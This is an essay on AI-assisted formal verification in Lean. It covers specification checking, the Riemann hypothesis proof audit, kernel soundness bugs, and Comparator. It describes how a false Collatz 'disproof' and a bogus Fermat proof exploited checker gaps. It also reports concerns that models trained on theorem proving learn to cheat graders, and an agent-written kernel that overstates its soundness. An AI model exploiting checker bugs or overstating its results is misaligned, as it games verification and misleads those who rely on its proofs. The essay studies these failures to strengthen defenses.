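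Existing code can serve as the specification when the job is to translate it. The start-up Theorem did this in lf-lean, an AI translation into Lean of *Logical Foundations*, a textbook written as Rocq code. For each of 1,276 statements, a tool generated the claim that the translation is equivalent to the original, and the AI had to prove it. People had to trust the rule that generates the claims, but didn't have to read every claim. This is an attractive way to modernize old software, but the translation keeps the old program's bugs, and new software has no original to translate.

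The remaining reply is that people need to read only the top-level theorem. If it covers the whole system, the specifications of the individual parts are just steps in the proof, and a mistake in one of them either breaks the proof or does no harm. This greatly reduces the reading, but people still have to read every definition and assumption the theorem uses. The flaw that made the xv6 crash theorem vacuous was in an assumption about the disk. Many projects also have no single top-level theorem. The repositories in Vero, for example, have more than three specifications for each function.

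### Atlas Computing and the limits of formal description

Atlas Computing, a nonprofit that Evan Miyazono founded in 2023, started with specifications. Its 2024 report *A Toolchain for AI-Assisted Code Specification, Synthesis and Verification* proposes tools that help people generate a formal specification and then validate it before an AI writes the program and the proof. This order matters because proving the wrong specification wastes work or, worse, gives people false confidence in the program.

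The CLEVER audit supports this diagnosis. People wrote half the references incorrectly, and AI agents found the mistakes, which is roughly the division of labour Atlas proposes. The audit is weaker evidence that such tools would work on a large system, because CLEVER's functions are tiny and its English descriptions are mostly clear.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, while many of the things people want from AI are about the physical world. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful to people would require a formal model of human biology accurate enough to support the proof, and nobody has one. Better tools may not remove this objection, which Dickson aims at proposals, including Tegmark's, to make powerful AI provably safe.

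I find the objection convincing for that purpose but mostly irrelevant to a compression library, whose specification relates bytes to bytes. The proof about xv6 is one of the cases in between. It depends on a model of the processor, and the researchers found a bug in the official model. But unlike human biology, a processor has a manual, and engineers design it to behave as the manual describes.

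### Why mathematics has it easier

In November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function, ζ, equals zero. It has deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge released on 20 November, is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. A joint statement certified it as correct the next day.

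The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what people had checked, following four questions from Xena. The statement came from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Volunteers then wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two independent tools, one of them Comparator, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers also accepted the export.

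The definitions also need checking, because a theorem about an altered ζ could look identical to one about the real ζ. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte.

That left very little to read, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through it clause by clause. In words, Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. The exception for negative even numbers is necessary because ζ is zero at all of them.

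The exception for 1 covers a point where ζ is mathematically undefined. Lean's functions must have a value everywhere, and since Lean defines 1/0 as 0, the construction happens to give ζ(1) the value (γ − log 4π)/2, about −0.977, where γ is Euler's constant. When the number theorist David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, it had no exception for 1, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, it would have made the formal statement false. Because the value isn't 0, the exception makes no difference, and this can be proved in Lean.

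Even here an expert's first version had a flaw, and colleagues caught it because many of them know how ζ should behave. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) also used the definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been hard with a badly wrong definition. A company's definition of a closed account rarely gets this much scrutiny.

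Alpöge's release also proves a more general hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to ζ, using statements written for the release. Two of these statements apply only where the real part of s is strictly greater than 0. With ≤ in place of <, they would have been false, because some Dirichlet L-functions have zeros where the real part is exactly 0.

The Lean code that accompanies AI-written mathematics does not always state the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena's count that in about 38 of 290 cases the code did not state the main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main theorem, but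 readers who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who include some of the people who know Lean best, welcome large-scale formalization in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* but worry about calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think rushing would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources. The Riemann check gives one reason to take them seriously. It was quick because people had already spent years agreeing on the definitions.

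Other mathematicians object that a correct proof of the right statement may still not be what they want. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the best-known prize in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

The Riemann proof, released two months later, fits their description well. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the formal proof checks, and has been writing a human-readable account of it with the help of three AI systems. The Lean proof is complete, but the 265-page draft of the account from 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims in classical language and does not yet prove any of them outright.

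Hales cares more about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in supporting science and civilization. Anyone can use the Riemann hypothesis in a further proof now, without waiting for Rubinstein to finish.

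## Whether the checker and the running program can be trusted

Several proof checkers accepted the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody can confirm the result by reading 17 million lines, so trust in the proof depends on the checkers having no soundness bug, a flaw that lets a checker accept a false statement. Verified software can also fail even when its proof is correct, because the proof is about the program as Lean defines it, while users run a compiled version.

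A single soundness bug can make all of a checker's results untrustworthy. If a checker accepts 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by any number x gives 0 = x, so every number equals zero. A few more steps like this prove any theorem, including that a broken program is correct. Lean users call such a failure a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof.

### Many kernels instead of one

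De Moura argued in March 2026 that Lean's proof checking can be trusted because its kernel is small, other people have written independent kernels, and a public arena tests them all, so a false proof would have to pass every one of them. An AI-assisted search for soundness bugs seemed to support his argument, finding seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel.

According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. Lean 4's kernel added features, mostly for speed, and these introduced some soundness bugs. Ordinary testing is poor at catching such bugs because they tend to come from errors the developer never thought of. A second kernel helps if its developer thought of different errors.

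Lean Kernel Arena opened in January 2026. It had five checkers by late February (Breitner 2026, *Lean Kernel Arena*) and listed 36 by late November, some of them variants of one another. Each checker has to reject 97 invalid proofs and accept 150 valid ones. The official kernel gets all of them right. The fastest checker gets through Mathlib in about a minute of processor time, while the official kernel takes 34 minutes, so running several kernels takes very little compute.

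But the 36 checkers are not all independent of one another. Nine of them still accept at least one invalid proof, and six of those nine accept the same one. The six include two pairs of variants, which leaves four apparently separate projects with the same mistake. One of the four is a kernel that an AI agent wrote entirely by itself. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", although it accepts two of the invalid proofs.

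Developers also have no complete written specification. Joachim Breitner, who runs the arena and works at Lean FRO, asked in February whether the specification was just the official kernel, including its odd corner cases. Developers who settle every doubt by copying the official kernel will also copy its bugs.

### What Comparator adds

Compiling a Lean file can run code in that file, and this code can change how Lean reads everything after it. Mathematicians use this to define convenient notation. A dishonest author could use it to make a false theorem look proved, even if the kernel has no bugs.

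Comparator is meant to prevent this. The person who wants the proof writes a file containing the statement and a blank for the proof, and the other party supplies a file with the blank filled in. According to Lean's *Comparator* documentation, the tool compiles the supplied file in a sandbox, which limits what its code can touch, and exports the result as plain data. It then checks that the statement and every definition it uses are unchanged and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Finally, it passes the exported proof to the kernel.

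Users can have Nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, check the proof as well. The guarantee then requires only one of the two kernels to be correct. This second check is off in the documentation's sample configuration.

### July 2026

On 22 July Lean FRO fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparator was not vulnerable to the bug. Lean (2026) explains in the release notes for version 4.32.1 that an attacker had to run code in the same process as the kernel to exploit it, and that such an attacker already had cruder ways to cheat.

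Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Collatz conjectured that every positive starting number eventually reaches 1, and no one had found a counterexample. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of Nanoda both accepted Kumar's disproof.

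The official kernel's mistake involved nested inductive types. An inductive type is a kind of data defined by the ways of building it, and it is nested when it appears inside another type, as in this harmless tree:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node (children : List Tree)
```

When a definition describes a tree whose nodes each hold a list of trees, Lean's official kernel first translates it into a simpler definition. In certain cases the translation dropped part of the original, and the kernel never checked that part. Nanoda did check it, but the old version had an unrelated gap in its checks. The false proof put an expression that old Nanoda would accept in the part that the official kernel did not check.

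De Moura wrote a postmortem in August, which skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Jeremy Chen had reported the Nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had a fix a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available.

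Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. Lean FRO pushed a fix one hour after the report, but the false proof had by then been public for three days.

This bug did get past Comparator. In the notes for version 4.32.2, Lean (2026) urged anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update Nanoda too, and Lean FRO promised more hardening, testing and independent checkers. Version 4.33.0 followed on 10 August with twelve changes to the kernel. Going by the descriptions in Lean (2026), five fixed soundness problems, including the two from July. Two of the five could affect people who used Comparator without an external checker such as Nanoda. The other seven mostly added checks as a precaution.

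### What a second kernel is worth

De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs and an up-to-date Nanoda would have rejected it. He is right about this case, but it weakens the stronger claim that every extra kernel makes a false proof vastly less likely.

Extra kernels help against both accidental errors and an AI that keeps trying until something passes, but they help much more against accidents. Suppose each of two kernels would wrongly accept one in a thousand of the faulty proofs people write by accident. If the kernels' errors are unrelated, only one in a million of those proofs will get past both. An adversary, however, can search for a bug in each kernel separately and then build a proof that uses both bugs. The effort required is closer to the sum of the two searches than to their product, plus the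 work of fitting the bugs together, which may not always be possible.

A kernel copied from another gives even less protection. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, handles inductive types with code ported from the official kernel, and it had the same bug. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation".

### Paulson's case for a smaller kernel

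*Why is it all in the kernel?*, published in Machine Logic, is Lawrence Paulson's response to the false disproof. Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, was careful not to gloat, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He objects to the design of Lean's kernel, which has complicated built-in rules for inductive types and recursive functions. He would rather construct them outside the kernel from simpler logic.

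*50 years of proof assistants* describes the approach Isabelle follows, which began with Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant from the 1970s. A small module, the kernel, contains the basic rules of inference, and only the kernel can create an object of type "theorem". The code that defines something like `Tree` is outside the kernel and has to obtain each theorem from it. A bug in that code may make the definition fail or come out wrong, but it does not produce a false theorem. The kernel of HOL Light, another system of this kind, is only a few hundred lines long.

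The July bug was in the sort of code that Paulson wants to move out of the kernel, so the incident supports him. But constructing everything from simple logic, as his design requires, takes more work, and many proofs rely on the ability of Lean's kernel to evaluate recursive functions directly. LCF's designers also saw an advantage in not having to store whole proofs. Lean does store them, and Nanoda could not have checked the proof otherwise.

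Lean may be able to get some of the benefit without a redesign. Breitner's lean-inductive-models project translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms so that a simpler kernel can check them. An arena entry called ind-models, apparently the same project, classifies every valid and invalid test correctly and takes only about 7% longer than the official kernel to check Mathlib.

### When a correct proof is not enough

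*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an earlier test in which Gopinathan had a Claude agent test the Lean version of zlib. He removed the theorems, the documentation and the connection to the original C library so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of odd inputs, for about 19 hours.

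The absence of memory errors in the project's own code is a good result, but the proofs may not be the main reason for it, since the main theorem is not about memory. Lean's design already prevents most memory errors in ordinary Lean programs, verified or not, and Claude itself credited Lean's type system. The fuzzers checked for crashes and memory errors, so they might have missed a wrong output.

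Gopinathan compares the crash in the unverified ZIP module with the results of testing CompCert, a verified C compiler. In 2011, researchers found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimizations.

The fuzzers also exposed a bug in Lean's runtime. When a program allocates an array, the runtime adds a few bytes to the requested size for its own records. If the requested size is close to the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to a small number. The runtime then reserves too little memory, and the program may write far past the end of it. Proofs about Rust code have to rule out this kind of overflow explicitly, but the runtime is C++ code that no one had verified. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and every compiled Lean program depends on that runtime, including the checkers written in Lean.

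### A short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of gap while testing GPT-5.6 for code review. Its article *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the company used the gap to write a bogus proof of the theorem in a few lines, whereas Anthropic's genuine proof has 13 million lines.

Lean has a function that extracts part of a string. Given an extremely distant position, its logical definition returns an empty string, as expected, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Lean lets a proof run compiled code and use the result, which is convenient for long calculations. Trail of Bits proved one answer by ordinary reasoning and the other by running the compiled code, and together the two proofs gave a contradiction.

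The kernel was not at fault. Accepting an answer from compiled code adds an axiom to the proof, and Lean shows that axiom when a user lists the axioms the proof depends on. A typical proof in Mathlib uses at most three standard axioms, and this proof had a fourth. Comparator would have rejected the proof under the permitted axioms in its sample configuration. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

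The axiom list protects mathematicians well here, but it does much less for people who run verified software. Suppose a programmer had proved, by ordinary reasoning, that a function returns nothing when asked for text beyond the end of a message. The proof would have been valid and used only standard axioms, but the compiled program could still have returned the entire message, and the axiom list would not have revealed the error.

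Every function with separate logical and compiled versions carries this risk. In August, Lean added its first logical definition of floating-point numbers, which lets people prove things about calculations with decimals. According to the release notes for version 4.33.0, developers checked the definition against the native implementation on cases from a standard test suite. So a proof about floating-point code now depends partly on testing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoided this kind of gap in their operating-system proof by reasoning about the compiled machine code, though they still had to trust a model of the processor.

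### A $256 bet

Max and Thomas, who work on formal verification, have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof will fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers who examine and discuss it take 48 hours or more to discover that it is flawed. The flaw can be a subtle mistake in the statement or a bug in Lean. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

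Max has worked on formal methods for about eight years and has a background in security. He expects AI companies to train models heavily on theorem proving, because a computer can grade the answers. Models trained this way tend to learn to cheat the grader, and he sees no reason Lean should be an exception. He thinks some of the soundness bugs OpenAI reported to Lean FRO may have turned up when a model was cheating in training. Because models are improving quickly, he thinks experts will miss one of these tricks on a first look.

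Thomas writes and reviews code that extends Lean for the Mathlib Initiative. He agrees that models will cheat and that Lean has more soundness bugs, but he is counting on investigators to catch the cheating. The exported proof is inert data, so they can inspect it without running the author's code. They can also examine it in many different ways, and he thinks a trick that gets past the kernel will usually look wrong in at least one of them. The Collatz disproof supports his view. Writing its malformed definition back out as ordinary Lean source produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel, and both Claude and people who reviewed the disproof could tell it was a cheat.

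That example is easier than the cases Max has in mind, because everyone had reason to doubt a sudden disproof of Collatz. A plausible theorem with a small trick hidden in millions of lines would raise less suspicion, and the trick would take longer to find. Thomas also worries about this.

Max's easiest way to win is probably through a mistake in the statement, which would count even if Lean's kernel worked correctly. Experts have missed faulty specifications far more often than the kernel has accepted false proofs. Thomas concedes that his analysis barely covers this route.

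### Proving the checker correct

The most direct remedy for soundness bugs is to verify the kernel itself, which is the larger purpose of lean4lean. Because Carneiro wrote this checker in Lean, he can state and prove theorems about it there. He first defines Lean's logical rules precisely, then proves that the checker's functions follow them. The work has already exposed one soundness bug, which Lean's developers fixed.

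The lean4lean project is far from finished. Carneiro calls the rules for inductive types, which the official kernel mishandled in July, the largest remaining theoretical gap. In the arena, lean4lean now rejects all 97 invalid proofs, but it also rejects seven of the 150 valid ones.

A verified kernel would also not settle whether Lean's rules are consistent. Carneiro earlier proved on paper that they are, assuming standard set theory plus some axioms about very large infinite sets, but Lean 4 has since added features that the proof does not directly cover. As of January 2026, no one had formalized a soundness proof for Lean, according to *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (POPL 2026). The verification is also somewhat circular because Lean checks the proofs about lean4lean, so a bug in the official kernel could in principle let a false proof through.

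*Candle* (2025) describes a verified version of HOL Light, whose logic is simpler than Lean's. The program's correctness theorem covers the machine code that runs, and guarantees that every theorem the program exports is valid in higher-order logic. Kumar, who published the false Collatz disproof, is one of Candle's creators. Before Candle could replace Lean's kernel, someone would first have to translate Mathlib from Lean's logic into higher-order logic.
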